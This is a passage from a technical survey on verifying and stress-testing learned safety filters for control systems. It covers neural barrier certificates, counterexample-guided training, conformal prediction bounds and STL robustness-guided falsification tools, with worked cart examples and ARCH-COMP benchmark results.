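This test determined whether the two cart networks were valid barriers. At a corner, it has to hold for every region that shares a piece of the boundary there, whereas the 2023 condition has to hold for only one. The stricter test still accepts every valid barrier, because f is continuous. If the motion pointed outwards for region i at the corner, it would also point outwards at nearby boundary states inside region i, and trajectories would leave there. If ten regions meet at a point, the 2023 method may have to consider 1,023 combinations, while the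 new one considers at most ten regions.

The condition can also show that a barrier is invalid. For each region, an optimiser looks for the boundary state with the lowest value of w_i · f(x), and any state where this value is negative is a counterexample. In a nonlinear system the optimiser may miss the true minimum, so if it finds no counterexample, Ren and colleagues use dReal to seek a proof. They argue that the 2023 method can only verify invariance, because standard optimisers cannot handle its strict inequalities and the relaxed version may reject valid barriers.

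They trained 24 barriers for four systems and reached a verdict on all of them.

| System | State variables | Barriers | Refuted | Shortest and longest run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 seconds, 13 minutes |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 seconds, 5.5 hours |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 2 | 8 seconds, 6.3 hours |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 minutes, 8.6 hours |

Thirteen of the 24 barriers had two hidden layers, including six of the seven that were refuted. The 2023 method verified five of the 24 and gave no answer or ran out of memory on the other 19. In the longest runs, listing the regions took nearly all the time. SEEV speeds up this step, but Ren and colleagues did not time their method against it.

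The condition does not include a command, so applying it to a filter requires first choosing a command for each state, such as full braking for the cart. A refutation then applies only to that choice, and another command might have kept the state inside the set.

### Training on counterexamples

In each round of counterexample-guided training, the network trains on a set of samples, and a verifier searches for states where the barrier fails. Any that it finds are added to the samples for the next round. The loop ends when the verifier proves the barrier valid or the designer stops it. A proof is not guaranteed, because fixing the barrier at one state can break it at another.

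The SEEV experiments show how much the loop can help. Zhang and colleagues trained four sizes of network for each of two systems, three times each, with a limit of 50 epochs. Training with counterexamples produced a valid barrier in 12 of 24 runs, compared with only one of 24 without them. Even with counterexamples, all three runs failed for one network size.

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) show visually what training on samples can miss in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. Their pendulum must stay within 150 degrees of upright and keep its angular speed within 4 radians per second, using limited torque. They trained a smooth, non-ReLU network on a fixed set of 100,000 states and stopped after 200 epochs. A denser set of test states then revealed areas where no allowed torque satisfied the CBF condition. When they resumed training with a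 verifier in the loop, the network passed after 240 epochs.

Their verifier divides the state space into boxes. For each box, it computes bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the pendulum's motion, and combines them into a lower bound on the quantity that must not be negative. If the lower bound is negative, it splits the box and tries again, down to a minimum size. A box that passes is proven safe to certify, since the quantity cannot be negative anywhere in it. But a box can fail even if every state in it is fine, because the calculation assumes all three can take their worst values at once. The centres of the failed boxes go into the training data anyway.

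To compare methods, Wang and colleagues counted violations on a grid of one million pendulum states.

| Method | States that violate the condition | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Value function computed on a coarse grid | 1.9% | 5 seconds |
| Value function computed on a finer grid | 0.0064% | 104 seconds |
| Neural barrier trained on a million samples, no verifier | 0.0013% | 585 seconds |
| Neural barrier with a general solver in the loop, stopped without a proof | 0.77% | 5,312 seconds |
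| Neural barrier with the box verifier in the loop | 0% | 1,214 seconds |

The third row amounts to about 13 states in a million, so a test with 10,000 random states would include none of them almost nine times out of ten.

Such percentages are a common measure of a barrier's validity, but they mix errors of different kinds. The pendulum test applies the CBF condition throughout the permitted states, whereas forward invariance depends only on the boundary. A violation well inside the safe set leaves the filter's optimiser without a solution at that state, but the state does not leave the set at once, as it would with the same violation at the boundary. The percentage also does not measure how often the closed loop visits the bad states, which is one reason it predicted the collision rates in the study by Givens and colleagues so poorly. Coverage matters too, because a barrier that marks only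 a small region as safe may pass easily and be of little use.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. The method passes whole sets of states through the network, rather than single states, and computes bounds that contain every possible output. It encloses the boundary in a collection of small sets, bounds the barrier's rate of change on each, and penalises the worst value. A loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid, so training stops.

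They tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, again without a control input, and ran it ten times on each, using a different random seed for the network's initial weights each time. Every run succeeded, and average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, an established tool for counterexample-guided training, succeeded in every run on ten of the systems, but in 90% of runs on one with two variables, 80% on one with eight and 70% on one with six. The new method was faster on nine of the 13 systems, but on one of the others it took 19 seconds and FOSSIL took 0.1.

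The perfect success rate depends on suitable settings. In a further experiment, Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network and the fineness of the enclosure on three of the systems. On one system, the same network succeeded in none of ten runs with a coarser enclosure and in all ten with a finer one. On another, a network with a single linear layer never succeeded, and the best of the 12 combinations of network and enclosure succeeded in 90% of runs. A failed run may only mean that the network was too simple or the bounds too loose, so it doesn't show that the system is unsafe or that no barrier exists.

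### Conformal prediction

When the network is too large for a proof, designers can settle for a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction uses random test cases to estimate how large a model's error on the next case is likely to be. For a learned value function, designers draw N states at random and simulate the backup policy from each. The error at a state is the learned value minus the smallest safety margin during the run. Let δ be the k-th smallest error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For another state drawn from the same distribution, the smallest margin is at least the learned value minus δ, with probability at least 1 − ε. The filter can then intervene when the learned value drops to δ rather than to zero.

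For ε = 5%, 99 states are enough, and δ is the 95th smallest error. For ε = 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 states. The number of states needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, which is a major advantage over exact checks. The probability averages over the random choice of both the test states and the new state, so an unlucky set of test states can give a δ that is too small.

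The larger weakness is that the guarantee applies to states drawn at random, while the states reached in closed loop depend on the controller and the dynamics. For example, the cart's faulty barrier is d − v²/12, with full braking as the backup, but the true margin is d − v²/10, so the error is v²/60. If the test speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, 95% of the errors are below about 1.5 m, and with many samples the correction δ is close to that value. Suppose the cart then approaches the wall at a steady 10 m/s with a switching filter. Without the correction, the filter brakes at 8.3 m and the cart hits the wall at 4.1 m/s. With it, the filter brakes at 9.8 m and the cart still hits the wall at 1.3 m/s. The statistical guarantee is correct, but this cart crashes every time because it always approaches at one of the few speeds where the correction is too small.

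Designers can avoid this problem by sampling complete runs of the closed loop instead of single states. The guarantee then covers new runs whose starting states and disturbances come from the same distribution, but not runs in which an adversary picks the disturbances to cause a crash.

### Violating states and failing trajectories

A state that violates the barrier's condition and a trajectory that ends in a crash are both called counterexamples, but neither implies the other. In the Decay system of Ren and colleagues, every trajectory runs straight towards the origin. The starting states surround the origin and the unsafe states lie well away from it, so no trajectory can fail. Two of the four barriers trained for this system were still wrong, and a search for failing trajectories could not have exposed them.

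The cart's first network, h_A, is a similar case. It requires at least the true stopping distance at every speed up to 10 m/s, so full braking stops the cart before the wall from every state in its set. The claim of forward invariance is still false, because a cart that starts 2 m from the wall at 4 m/s leaves the set immediately even under full braking, although it stops 0.4 m short of the wall.

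Even when the violating states are dangerous, the closed loop may never reach them. With the barrier d − v²/12, a switching filter lets the cart drive into the wrongly accepted states, as in the crash above. A CBF filter with the same barrier and α(h) = h keeps the cart from reaching the wall when it approaches from 30 m at 10 m/s. The filter starts to slow the cart at about 18 m and never brakes much harder than 4 m/s². The certificate is still wrong, because it also covers an unsafe start at 9 m and 10 m/s. An engineer who finds a violating state therefore has to check whether a run from that state ends in a failure, which a simulation can show, and whether the system can get there from its normal starting states, which usually takes a search.

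In the opposite case, the barrier passes but the system fails. The proof assumes that there are no pushes or late commands and that the filter applies the right condition at corners. The filter of Zhang and colleagues solves a separate problem for each region that meets at a corner, then picks the resulting command closest to the nominal one. The proof does not apply to a filter that uses whatever gradient the neural network software returns at a corner.

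All these proofs also assume that the command can change at every instant, but computers issue commands at intervals. Wang and colleagues used a learned barrier as a filter while a simulated robot learned to navigate around an obstacle, and none of the training runs had a collision, but they describe the gap between continuous control and its implementation on digital hardware as an open question. In the cart example, this gap can cause a crash even with the exact barrier d − v²/10. Let α(h) = 20h, which the theory permits, and let the filter act every 0.1 s. When the cart is 10.6 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, h is 0.6 and the filter allows any acceleration up to 1 m/s², so a nominal controller can hold its speed. When the filter next acts, the cart is 9.6 m from the wall but needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 2 m/s.

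## Simulation searches guided by temporal logic

Testers can use the robustness score of signal temporal logic (STL) to guide a search through simulated runs and find out whether the closed loop ever crashes after reaching a state where the certificate is wrong.

### From a requirement to a score

An STL formula consists of statements about single moments, each of the form g(x) > 0. For "the gap is above zero", g is the gap d. The robustness of such a statement at time t is the value of g at that time. The robustness ρ of longer formulas follows from the definitions that Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) use in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*:

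| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A, from time a to time b | the lowest value of ρ(A) in that period |
| eventually A, from time a to time b | the highest value of ρ(A) in that period |

"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if negative.

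In two simulations, the cart starts at 10 m/s with its brakes fully on. It starts 9 m from the wall in the first, where the barrier d − v²/12 wrongly indicated safety, and 12 m away in the second. The simulator does not treat the wall as solid, so the gap can become negative.

| Time | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, start at 9 m | 9 m | 4.63 m | 1.5 m | −0.38 m | −1 m |
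| Gap, start at 12 m | 12 m | 7.63 m | 4.5 m | 2.63 m | 2 m |

For the specification "the gap is always above zero", robustness is the lowest value in each row, −1 for the first run and 2 for the second. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness as the largest disturbance of the signal that still leaves the specification satisfied. In the second run, every gap could be almost 2 m smaller without a crash.

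A second requirement is that the cart eventually slows below 1 m/s. Its robustness is the highest value of 1 − v during a run, which is 1 in both runs because the cart stops after two seconds. For the run from 9 m, the two requirements have robustness −1 when joined by "and" and 1 when joined by "or".

The formula determines what a negative score refutes. For example, in the run that refuted the network h_A in the previous section, "h_A is never negative" has a robustness of about −0.23, while "the gap is always above zero" has a robustness of 0.4. STL can also express requirements on the filter's timing, such as that it always hands back control within two seconds of an override.

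### The search loop

Suppose a falsification tool is testing the cart, which starts 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and immediately brakes fully, while a gusty wind accelerates it towards the wall by up to 1 m/s².

1. Describe the input with a few numbers. The wind could follow any curve, so the tester reduces it to three control points, each of which sets the push for one second. The optimiser now has to search a cube rather than an infinite space of curves.
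2. Simulate the closed loop with one choice of these numbers.
3. Compute the robustness of the run.
4. Pass the result to the optimiser, which proposes the next input.
5. Stop when the robustness is negative or the simulation budget runs out.

A short search might go like this:

| Run | Push in the first, second and third second (m/s²) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1.4 |
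| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.4 |

Runs 2 and 3 show that an early push does more harm than a late one, because the cart carries the extra speed for longer. Run 4 builds on this result and ends in a crash. The optimiser needs only the inputs and the scores, not the filter's code.

Optimisers differ in how they use earlier scores. Simulated annealing takes random steps from the current input and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it escape local optima. The cross-entropy method repeatedly concentrates its sampling around the best inputs so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested inputs, and uses those predictions to choose the next input. Elimelech and colleagues caution that users often choose this model's assumptions for ease of computation, and that its performance can drop sharply for complex formulas.

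### How the tools differ

S-TaLiRo, the MATLAB toolbox that Chou and colleagues used for comparison, follows this loop with a choice of optimisers. Its Python successor, Ψ-TaLiRo, lets users add their own. Breach is a similar toolbox that other tools build on. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools in an annual competition for falsifying simulated systems.

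The table includes their results for two requirements on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The first is that the speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds. The second is that the car stays in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Each entry gives the number of trials out of ten in which the tool found a violation, followed in brackets by the average number of simulations in those trials.

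| Tool | How it chooses the next input | Speed limit | Fourth gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling (baseline) | Ignores earlier scores | 0 | 10 (48) |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a cheap approximate model, then checks the result on the real one | 0 | 10 (31) |
| ATheNA | Combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand | 0 | 10 (119) |
| CRLFal | Trains a policy by reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (23) |
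| FalCAuN | Learns a finite automaton and searches it exhaustively | – | – |
| FlexiFal | Fits a decision tree that predicts robustness | – | 10 (103) |
| ForeSee | Selects parts of the formula to attack one at a time | 8 (473) | 10 (40) |
| GLLMPro | Asks a language model | 10 (1) | 10 (161) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 10 (37) |

ForeSee avoids a weakness of the robustness rules, which can compare quantities on very different scales. For example, another transmission requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first four seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 30, the robustness is the larger of 400 and 5. The score is 400 whatever the car's speed, so it gives the optimiser no information about speed until the engine stays below its limit.

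ARIsTEO is meant for models that take hours to simulate. It searches an approximate model for failures. If a failure it finds does not occur in the real model, it uses the new data to improve the approximation and searches again. FalCAuN allows only a few values for each input, such as a throttle at 0, 50 or 100. It learns an automaton, which it can reuse to test several requirements.

CRLFal and GLLMPro appeared in 2026. CRLFal chooses inputs step by step during a run, like the trained adversaries covered in a later section. Its reward reflects how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation, so the policy gets feedback before the run ends. GLLMPro sends OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores so far. The model returns up to eight proposals at a time, and GLLMPro discards any that are malformed, duplicated or out of range.

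In every trial, the language model's first simulation broke the speed limit. The prompt keeps the original signal names, so the model could probably infer that an open throttle and no braking would make the car go fast. The benchmark has also been public for years and may have been in the model's training data. In the fourth-gear test, where no input is obvious, the model needed over three times as many simulations as random sampling.

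### Reading the competition results

Participants ran their tools on their own machines, with ten trials for each requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial, up from 300 in 2021. Menghi (2023) explains in *ARCH-COMP 2023* that the higher limit allows a more accurate comparison on difficult benchmarks. Khandait and colleagues declared no overall winner in 2026 because no tool clearly outperformed all the others.

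The tools competed on unequal terms. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per trial, while Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian search had 1,500 to share among all the requirements for a model. ATheNA's team wrote the tool's scores after reverse-engineering each model. For one gear requirement, the score rewards throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50%, in that order, which is much more guidance than a tester of an unfamiliar filter would have.

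The averages also leave out unsuccessful trials. On a requirement that five cars in a line keep their distance, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations and random sampling 397, but ATheNA found a failure in only three trials and random sampling in six. If every unsuccessful trial used its full budget, ATheNA ran about 3,500 simulations per failure found and random sampling about 1,400.

Random sampling is a strong baseline on many of these problems. With the fixed form of input, where the pedals can change only every five seconds, it found violations of nine of the ten transmission requirements in every trial. Failures of a well-trained filter should be rarer. If a fraction p of inputs leads to failure, random sampling needs 1/p simulations on average to find one, so a search limited to 1,500 simulations is very unlikely to find a failure that affects one input in 100,000.

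The form of the input can matter more than the optimiser. *Results on the Falsification Benchmarks* (2018) notes that allowing the input to change more often makes falsification easier. The competition has a free form, in which each team may use any piecewise continuous signal, and a fixed form, which uses abrupt steps. In the free form, Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian search joined its control points with smooth curves and never found a violation of the requirement that the car stay in first gear after shifting into it. In the fixed form, it found a violation in every trial, after ten simulations on average. The free form also allows steps, so the requirement could be violated in both forms, but in the free form the tool was not searching the inputs that violate it.

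A search can also miss a violation because of the tools used. In 2026, no participating tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. Khandait (2025) reports in *ARCH-COMP 2025* that the tool FReaK found violations in all ten trials that year, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, fits a linear model to the simulations, computes the states this model can reach and picks the least robust trajectory among them.

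### The F-16 benchmark

One benchmark in the competition is itself a safety system, a simulation model of ground collision avoidance in an F-16. The aircraft and its controllers have 16 continuous variables, and a finite-state machine directs the recovery manoeuvre. The requirement is that the altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. There is no input during the run, so the search concerns only the aircraft's initial attitude:

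| Angle | Range |
|---|---|
| Roll | 36° to 51° |
| Pitch | −72° to −63° |
| Yaw | −67.5° to −22.5° |

Every run begins with the F-16 banked and in a steep dive. In all ten trials, Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian search found a starting state that leads to a ground collision, after an average of 123 simulations. Three other searches also succeeded in every trial, averaging 46, 147 and 389 simulations. Probably none of these was plain random sampling, because Khandait's 2025 report and Khandait (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024*, both list the F-16 among the problems on which nobody had run it.

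Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, found no collision in ten trials of up to 2,000 simulations each. Pedrielli, Khandait and Chotaliya (2021) developed it, in *Part-X*, to make unsuccessful searches statistically meaningful. It divides the input range into regions and fits each with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction. It labels regions as safe or failing where the prediction is clear enough and subdivides the rest. It then estimates the falsifying volume, the share of the input range that leads to a violation. For the F-16, both ends of the 95% confidence interval for this share were zero.

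Both algorithms come from the same team and were tested on the same problem. The competition sets the same starting ranges for everyone, and Menghi's 2023 report gives those ranges too, so the age of Part-X's result, which already appeared in 2024, does not explain the difference. If the collisions are genuine, the upper bound is wrong. Part-X assumes that robustness varies continuously near each input, so a start with clearly negative robustness is surrounded by other failing starts, and the falsifying volume is greater than zero.

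The contradiction also appears in other benchmarks:

| Requirement | Part-X: trials with a violation | Part-X: upper 95% bound on falsifying volume | Results of other searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 stays above the ground | 0 of 10 | 0 | Bayesian search: 10 of 10, after 123 simulations |
| Car stays in second gear after shifting into it | 10 of 10 | 0 | Random sampling: 10 of 10, after 74 simulations |
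| Fuel controller keeps its error small at high power | 0 of 10 | 0 | Random sampling: 0 of 10; FlexiFal: 10 of 10, after 170 simulations |

The second-gear result is the clearest. The competition's checker confirmed the violations, and random search needed an average of 74 simulations to find one, which implies that a little over 1% of inputs fail. Part-X found violations in every trial, yet its upper bound on the share of failing inputs was zero.

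Random tests alone cannot bound the failure rate at zero. If N random inputs all pass, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/N of all inputs fail, which is 0.15% for 2,000 passes. A tighter bound requires assumptions about the untested inputs, which Part-X models with Gaussian processes. If these predict safe behaviour in a region that contains a small pocket of failures, the algorithm may label the region safe and stop searching there.

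This may have happened with the F-16. ATheNA's hand-written score favours the largest roll angle and the steepest dive, which suggests that the starting conditions that lead to failure lie near one edge of the range. The Bayesian search begins with 100 sampled points, and in at least half of its trials none of them failed, so failures are probably uncommon. But they cannot be extremely rare if several tools find them within a few hundred simulations. If Part-X had spread its full budget evenly, it would probably have found them in at least one of its ten trials, so it either sampled unevenly, stopped early or ran with an undocumented difference in its settings.

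Like the guarantees from conformal prediction, such bounds also apply only to random inputs, not to those that an opponent picks or that normal operation favours. For the fuel controller, random sampling found no violation in ten trials, so the falsifying volume may really be close to zero. Yet FlexiFal found a violation every time, and another tool found one in its first simulation.

The F-16 collisions are also limited evidence. The competition's independent checker does not support this benchmark, so nobody reran the submitted starting conditions on the reference platform. Several tools reported collisions, which makes a shared error less likely, but they all used the same model. The competition also does not test whether any controller could have recovered from these dives. The results therefore apply to this model of the system, not to the aircraft that have flown with the system.

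### Checking reported failures

Since 2021 the organisers have asked participants to submit the inputs behind each reported failure. A separate program checks that the inputs lie within the permitted range, that the run violates the formula and that the reported robustness agrees with this result. In 2026 the program did not confirm every failure, more because of problems with interpretation and file formats than because of the systems under test.

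FalCAuN evaluates formulas in discrete time, so it can miss what happens between its observation points. Suppose the cart must at some moment be between 6 m and 7 m from the wall, where a scanner reads its label. In the run from 12 m above, the gap is 7.63 m after half a second and 4.5 m after one second. A tool that checks only these moments would report a violation, although the cart passed the scanner between them. FalCAuN can also use the highest and lowest values between its observation points, but this does not solve the problem for formulas that nest one "always" or "eventually" inside another. In all ten trials, it reported violations of one such formula about the line of cars that the checker did not confirm.

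One fuel-control requirement applies only while the throttle angle is below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO found failures just below this limit, but the angle was rounded to exactly 61.2 in the export file, so the checker rejected the input as invalid. Khandait and colleagues conclude that both programs were right and that the file's limited precision caused the error.

In 2025 the checker wrongly rejected several failures of a neural network that controls a levitating magnet. People inspected the runs by hand and found that the failures were real. The checker's developer had not joined that year's competition, and the organisers ran out of time to find the cause. Testers should therefore replay a rejected counterexample as carefully as a crash. For a learned filter, they should save the exact inputs, the simulator's time step and the network's weights, because a small rounding difference can make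 the filter intervene one cycle earlier or later.

### Learned controllers and learned filters

None of the competition's benchmarks contains a learned safety filter. The F-16 system is a filter, but engineers designed its rules by hand. The magnet and the steam condenser use neural networks as their main controllers, with nothing to override them. The magnet's controller was easy to break with the free form of input. Random sampling succeeded in every trial, after 39 simulations on average.

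Elimelech and colleagues adapted the search to a more realistic setting than the competition's by testing a neural network that steers a car around obstacles. The car's sensor readings depend on where it has driven, so a tester cannot choose them freely. Their method instead searches over environments, and the simulator generates the readings. It makes local changes to an environment and recomputes only the part of the run that those changes affect. In their experiments, it outperformed the alternatives they tried.

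Müller and colleagues trained a ship controller with reinforcement learning and searched for scenarios in which it violates the maritime traffic rules. The rules have the form "if two ships meet in a certain way, the one that must give way changes course in time", so a run in which the ships never meet satisfies them trivially. The researchers therefore search first for an encounter, and only then minimise the robustness of the required manoeuvre. The other ship must also obey the rules, so the search cannot produce a violation simply by making that ship sail recklessly. Adding the failing scenarios to the training data made the controller comply more consistently, but a controller trained on the failures from one search may still fail in scenarios found by another.

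The same loop can test a learned filter if the simulator runs the filter together with the nominal controller and the plant. The search can choose the starting state, the disturbances and the nominal controller's commands, since the filter is supposed to keep the system safe whatever that controller proposes. However, a working filter intervenes just when robustness is about to fall, so many different inputs can produce nearly the same robustness, which gives the optimiser little information about which inputs to try next.

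## Why a filter's switching makes failures hard to search for

Suppose the cart's filter keeps a margin of 0.5 m. It brakes fully as soon as d − 0.5 − v²/10 reaches zero, and keeps braking until the cart stops. The cart starts 20 m from the wall at 5 m/s. A falsification tool searches for a constant nominal acceleration that makes the smallest gap negative.

| Nominal command (m/s²) | −2.5 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | +2 | +5 |
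|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap (m) | 15 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every command above −0.64 m/s², or 56% of the permitted range, ends with the same robustness of 0.5.

Now suppose the filter has a fault that makes it brake 1 m too late if the cart is moving at 9.0 to 9.1 m/s when braking should begin. Only commands between about 2.46 and 2.58 m/s² produce this speed, and they end in a crash with a robustness of about −1. The commands on either side still score 0.5. An optimiser that follows the score gets no further guidance once it reaches the edge of the plateau. Random sampling doesn't use the score and hits the failing band about once in 83 runs.

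*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that a switching filter acts only at the boundary of the safe set. Commands too mild to bring the system to that boundary therefore still produce different scores. CBF filters can act earlier, and *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats α as the setting that controls how early. A more cautious filter, which acts earlier, alters more of the inputs that a search tries and probably makes the score flat across more of them.

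The cart's plateau is calculated, and none of the comparisons below measured one on a learned filter. A real network would have small errors at most speeds, which would add ripples to the plateau. The ripples are informative because each stopping gap differs from 0.5 m by roughly the network's error at the moment of takeover, but they are easy to miss beside a slope 15 m high. A tester can restrict the search to commands that trigger the filter, much as Müller and colleagues searched for an encounter between ships before searching for a violation.

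### Scores from inside the filter

The filter's internal quantities can vary even when the smallest gap does not. For example, a CBF filter might use α(h) = h and the barrier d − 0.5 − 2v, which requires a gap of two seconds of travel plus the 0.5 m margin. The nominal controller approaches from far away at constant speed. In every run up to 20 m/s, the gap shrinks towards 0.5 m and never falls below it, but the hardest braking increases with the approach speed.

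| Approach speed | Gap the cart approaches | Hardest braking | Braking left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.25 m/s² | 3.75 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 0.5 m | 3.75 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 m | 5 m/s² | 0 |

Above 20 m/s, the cart reaches states where no allowed command satisfies the constraint, and the outcome depends on the filter's fallback. A search can follow a steady slope towards these states if it minimises the remaining braking, but not if it minimises the gap.

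The size of the correction, ‖u − u_nom‖, is another candidate score. In these runs it equals the braking, because the nominal command is zero. But at any given state, a nominal command of full acceleration adds 5 m/s² to the correction without making the situation more dangerous. A search could therefore raise this score just by making the nominal controller more aggressive.

The value of h is easy to record, but it comes from the network under test. For example, the faulty barrier d − v²/12 is positive at 9 m and 10 m/s, where a crash is already unavoidable. A better search target is the difference between the learned value at the start of a run and the smallest margin that follows. Conformal prediction estimates this error from random states, whereas a search would look for its maximum.

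The evidence for such objectives is indirect. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a value function to estimate the smallest total correction needed from a given state onward. The filter uses it to make small corrections early, even when the current command is admissible. Testers could use the same function to rank starting states, but the paper uses it to design better filters.

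The closest test results come from ATheNA, which uses hand-written scores. On the competition's pacemaker model, Khandait and colleagues report that ATheNA found a violation in all ten trials, after 130 simulations on average. Random sampling succeeded in eight trials and needed an average of 572 simulations. When the requirement was a limit on engine speed, however, ATheNA needed 179 simulations and random sampling needed only eight. Neither model contains a safety filter, so these results show only that a hand-written score can help or hinder a search.

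### Jumps in the score

A filter that checks the state at intervals can make robustness jump when the starting state changes slightly. Suppose it checks every 0.1 s and starts braking if d − 0.5 − v²/10 is zero or less. A cart that holds 10 m/s travels 1 m between checks. If it starts at 20.5 m, the filter brakes at the 10.5 m check and the cart stops 0.5 m from the wall. If it starts 1 cm further away, the filter passes the command at 10.51 m and doesn't brake until 9.51 m, so the cart crashes with a robustness of −0.49. Robustness climbs back to 0.5 as the starting gap grows to 21.5 m, then drops again.

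When a different constraint becomes active in an optimisation filter, the slope of the command usually changes abruptly, but the command itself doesn't jump. It can jump when no command satisfies all the constraints and a fallback takes over. A tiny difference in the input can also determine whether a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right, making the rest of the run very different. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly.

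Jumps are a problem for Bayesian optimisation because it usually fits one Gaussian process to the whole input range, with one estimate of how quickly the score varies. A jump in one place distorts that estimate everywhere. Part-X, the algorithm of Pedrielli and colleagues, fits a separate model to each region instead:

1. In each undecided region, it runs some spread-out tests, then more where the model expects the largest improvement on the lowest score so far.
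2. It uses the model to estimate a lower and an upper limit for the score across the region. If the lower limit is above zero, it labels the region safe. If the upper limit is below zero, it labels the region failing.
3. It cuts each remaining region in half along a randomly chosen input and repeats the process.
4. It continues to test labelled regions, mostly where the model gives failure the highest probability, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.

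This confines the effect of a jump to the small regions around it. A plateau is harder to handle because if every test in a region scores 0.5, the model predicts 0.5 throughout with almost no uncertainty, and Part-X labels the region safe. On the faulty cart, 40 random commands would all miss the failing band about six times in ten.

Pedrielli and colleagues compared Part-X with random sampling on the competition's hand-designed F-16 filter. They varied the starting altitude and ran each method 50 times.

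| Starting altitude | Share of starts that fail, estimated by random sampling | Part-X: runs with a failure | Random sampling: runs with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 0.07% | 50 | 50 |
| 2,338 ft | 0.0002% | 35 | 15 |
| 2,338.2 ft | 0.00008% | 23 | 6 |
| 2,338.4 ft | None found | 4 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 ft | None found | 0 | 0 |

Random sampling did as well as Part-X at 2,300 ft, where failures were least rare. At higher altitudes, Part-X's advantage is probably larger than the counts suggest. If only about two starts in a million fail, random sampling would need roughly 150,000 simulations per run to find a failure in 15 of 50 runs, whereas Part-X was limited to 5,000.

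The experiment supports using Part-X on a switching system with rare failures, but it does not test the plateau problem. The aircraft's lowest altitude depends on its initial attitude, so the score has a slope that the search can follow. Raising the starting altitude by 38 ft raised the lowest score that Part-X found by almost exactly 38 ft. These tests also used different starting angles and a larger budget than the competition, where Part-X found no collision.

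Another option is to ignore the score and search for a run that reaches a particular state. Engineers often use a series expansion to predict how changing the starting state will affect a run, but the expansion is hard to compute if the system switches mode depending on its state. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) instead trains a neural network, typically on 30 or 50 simulated runs, to estimate how to change the starting state so that the run reaches a target state at a given time. The method then simulates the new run, measures the remaining distance to the target and repeats.

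After five rounds on two switching oscillators, the remaining relative distance to the target was between 1% and 18%, depending on the target. On a quadrotor with six state variables and a neural controller, it was between 2% and 13%. None of these systems has a safety filter. For a filter, the target could be a state where a verifier has found the certificate to be wrong, and the search would show whether the closed loop can reach that state, even if the robustness score is flat.

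### Signals in different units

Robustness calculations compare numbers without regard to their units, and a filter can make this scale problem worse. Suppose the cart must avoid the wall and keep its brakes below 400 °C. The robustness is the smaller of the gap in metres and the temperature margin in degrees. Once the filter holds the smallest gap at 0.5 m, the score is 0.5 whether the brakes reach 100 °C or 399 °C.

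ForeSee avoids the comparison by scoring only one condition numerically and checking whether the others are true or false. If ForeSee selects the temperature, the score is the temperature margin if the cart avoids the wall and minus infinity if it does not. When "or" joins two conditions, the score is plus infinity if the unselected condition holds and the selected condition's robustness otherwise. In both cases, a negative score still means a violation.

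The best condition to select is not known in advance, so ForeSee runs a tree search over the formula. Each branch selects one part of the formula until a single condition remains. An optimiser then works on that condition for a while, and the branch receives a reward equal to the fall in the condition's score, divided by the highest score seen. ForeSee picks the next branch by adding a bonus to the rewards of branches it has rarely tried. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) describes an earlier method that makes similar choices for simpler formulas.

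This reward could mislead the search on a filtered system. On the cart, the gap falls by 97%, from 15 m to 0.5 m, so the branch keeps a high reward even after it stops making progress.

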